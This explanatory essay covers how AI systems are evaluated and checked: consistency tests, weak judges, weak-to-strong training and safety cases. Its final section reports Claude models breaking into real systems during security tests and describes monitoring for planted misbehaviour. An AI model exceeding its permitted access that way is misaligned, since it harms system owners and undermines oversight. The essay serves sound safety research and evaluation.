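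If two answers should be equal but differ by D, at least one is off by D/2 or more. Suppose a system gives an event a 30% chance, but a 70% chance when the question is worded differently. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of the forecasts is off by 20 percentage points or more.

The researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They made changes that should leave the score the same, or nearly so:

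| Change | Positions tested | Score moved by more than 0.05 | Score moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be severe. In one position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but after the move it recommended, it put Black's chance at 0%. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of three to seven. A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

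Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models, both now long out of date, on 380 forecasting questions. They measured each contradiction on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
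| P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both sides of the last rule equal the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the simpler rules but only slightly better on the last rule, so harder rules may keep exposing errors in stronger models.

Improving a model on one rule did not improve it on the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its failures on the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

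Researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail based on the original record but granted it when the researchers made the record worse. Another model predicted whether courts would find human rights violations. Rewording a randomly chosen fact seldom changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" predictions.

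A system can pass all such tests and still be wrong. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance satisfies the rules on opposites, rewording and joint events, but its forecasts contain no information about the future. Likewise, a court that always refuses bail never contradicts itself. More realistically, a model may reason correctly from a false premise and give wrong answers that agree with one another, including on a claim and its opposite.

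### When the judge is weaker than the model

A judge that grades models against its own answers can misrank models that are more accurate than it is. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, it marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right. It therefore gives A 95 and B 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90.

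Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the order always reverses in cases like this one, where every model correctly answers every question the judge gets right. They also had Llama 3 70B mark the answers of ten leading models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The judge's own accuracy was 79%, and it ranked the models badly out of order.

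A standard way to correct for a biased judge is to have people supply true labels for a small random sample of answers. These labels show how far the judge's marks are off on average, and the evaluator adjusts the judge's average over a much larger set by that amount. The result is right on average, however biased the judge is, but the method still needs some true labels.

The number of true labels needed for a given precision depends on the correlation r between the judge's marks and the true ones. Even with unlimited marks from the judge, that number falls only to 1 − r² times its original value. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better. They also prove that r² is at most 1/2 if the judge's marks are correct no more often than the model's answers, so such a judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

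As an example, take a model that is right 90% of the time and a judge whose marks are also right 90% of the time. Without the judge, it takes 900 true labels to estimate the model's accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point. The saving depends on which mistakes the judge makes:

- If it rejects every wrong answer, and all its mistakes are rejections of correct ones, r² is 0.44 and 500 labels are enough.
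- If half its mistakes are wrong answers that it accepts, r² is 0.20 and the evaluator needs about 720.
- If it accepts everything, it is still right 90% of the time, but the evaluator needs all 900.

In the best of these cases, the judge accepts 80% of the answers, and all of those are correct. Half of the answers it rejects are also correct.

The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that people can find out which, and that they choose the answers to label at random. It also assumes that the judge's marks are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers. When the judge gives graded scores instead, the researchers prove the limit only for the standard correction. The limit loosens if the judge is more accurate than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could cut the number of labels needed by up to three quarters.

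The number of labels needed depends heavily on whether the answers to label are chosen at random. If the evaluators in the example knew that the judge never accepts a wrong answer, they could label only the rejected ones, and 100 labels would be enough. But they could learn this only by labelling accepted answers too. In the researchers' experiments, dividing the answers into groups before sampling did not usually get round the limit.

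In tests on MMLU and a chatbot benchmark, the possible saving was usually well below half when the judge marked answers right or wrong. It exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) bases its estimate partly on the rates at which a judge accepts right and wrong answers. This extra information can help if those rates hold for the new model, but a judge's bias can vary between models.

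The theorem also applies to human judges. If a model is right more often than the people marking it, more of their marks cannot replace true labels.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

A weak judge may still be good enough to train a stronger model. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a model of GPT-4's level on labels from one of GPT-2's level. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the student outperformed its teacher and recovered a substantial part of the gap between the teacher's score and the score the student would have reached with true labels. For example, if those scores were 60% and 80%, a student that scored 72% would have recovered 60% of the gap.

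*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a theory of why this works. It assumes that the strong model already learned the relevant concepts in its earlier training, so the weak labels only have to show which of those concepts to use. On this account, the method can only bring out knowledge that the strong model already has.

What a strong model learns from a weak model's labels also depends on the type of error. If the weak model mislabels 20% of invoice lines at random, the strong model will find no pattern in the errors and may learn the correct rule from the rest. If the weak model labels every exempt line as taxable, the strong model can learn that mistake as a rule. More labels do not necessarily help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites a 2025 study in which the strong model's advantage eventually disappeared as the number of weak labels grew.

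Newer methods try to use the weak model's output more selectively. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the weak model's internal activations, which of its labels are correct. The strong model learns only from the labels predicted to be correct, then teaches a still stronger model. This chain worked better than having the weakest model teach the strongest directly. *DC-W2S* (2026) also selects the more reliable weak labels and uses them to train models that check individual steps of biological reasoning.

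In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answers instead of labeling them, and the strong model learns to respond without the comments as it would with them. The weak model doesn't need to know the correct answer, but its comments must not be misleading.

Researchers can tell that a student outperforms its teacher because they have reference answers. Without those answers, a disagreement between student and teacher could mean that the student has learned something new or made a mistake, and the teacher may be unable to tell which.

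### Whether models check better than they produce

The case for using models as checkers would be stronger if checking work were easier for them than producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that it usually is, and that the difference in difficulty should be larger in creative work, where a writer has to find something both good and new.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well models write and check solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems. Three models wrote solutions and then checked their own work step by step, while human annotators decided which steps were correct. The models consistently judged a larger share of the steps accurately than they had written correctly.

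This result shows that the models did better than accepting every step, but not that they caught most errors. If 70 of 100 steps are correct, a checker that accepts all 100 judges 70 of them correctly, which equals the share written correctly. A checker that judges 80 correctly might accept all 70 correct steps and catch only 10 of the 30 faulty ones.

Models may be no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them, since confirming a date from memory takes the same knowledge as recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an experiment that found this for Qwen-2 on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

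Which ability improves faster is less clear. *The Future of Facts* also cites a theory that the two converge when a model repeatedly trains on its own judgements, because the model can learn from itself only until its answers are as good as its judgement. Iyengar found that a larger share of stronger models' wrong programs pass the tests, which also suggests that checks can fall behind. Neither establishes a general trend.

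*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers that are accurate, cheap to run and hard to exploit exist only where formal rules apply, as in proofs, running programs and games. In a simulation, the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 answers, using a checker whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. This gave half the improvement a perfect checker would have given, so even a mediocre checker was useful. But the simulation assumed that the checker's errors were random. When Gao and colleagues optimised a model against a learned score in 2023, the score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

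### Splitting up the claim that a model is safe

Dividing a large claim into smaller ones can let people check more of it, as it does in debate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this approach to the risk that the company's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. The argument rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known problems is low. Outsiders can examine the claims separately, for example by testing how often Anthropic's monitoring catches planted misbehaviour.

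Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic has considered the right threats. Checking the other seven cannot confirm this, because nobody has designed a test for a threat missing from the list. Claude, the model family under assessment, also reviews the argument in the report. It might find a real gap, but its approval is weak evidence, since a model with harmful aims would have a reason to approve.

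METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

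That doubt makes a favourable result much less informative, just as a high false acceptance rate makes a passed test less convincing. Suppose low and high risk seem equally likely before an assessment. If the result is "low risk" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, a "low risk" result raises the chance of low risk only from 50% to 60%.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research too quickly. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but the reviewers thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A second reading of the evidence can therefore expose a doubtful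 judgement, although any error in Anthropic's data could affect both readings.

A check can also fail because it leaves out some of the material. After some Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR.

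Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Claude also would not have reviewed any incident that showed none of the signs used in the initial scan.
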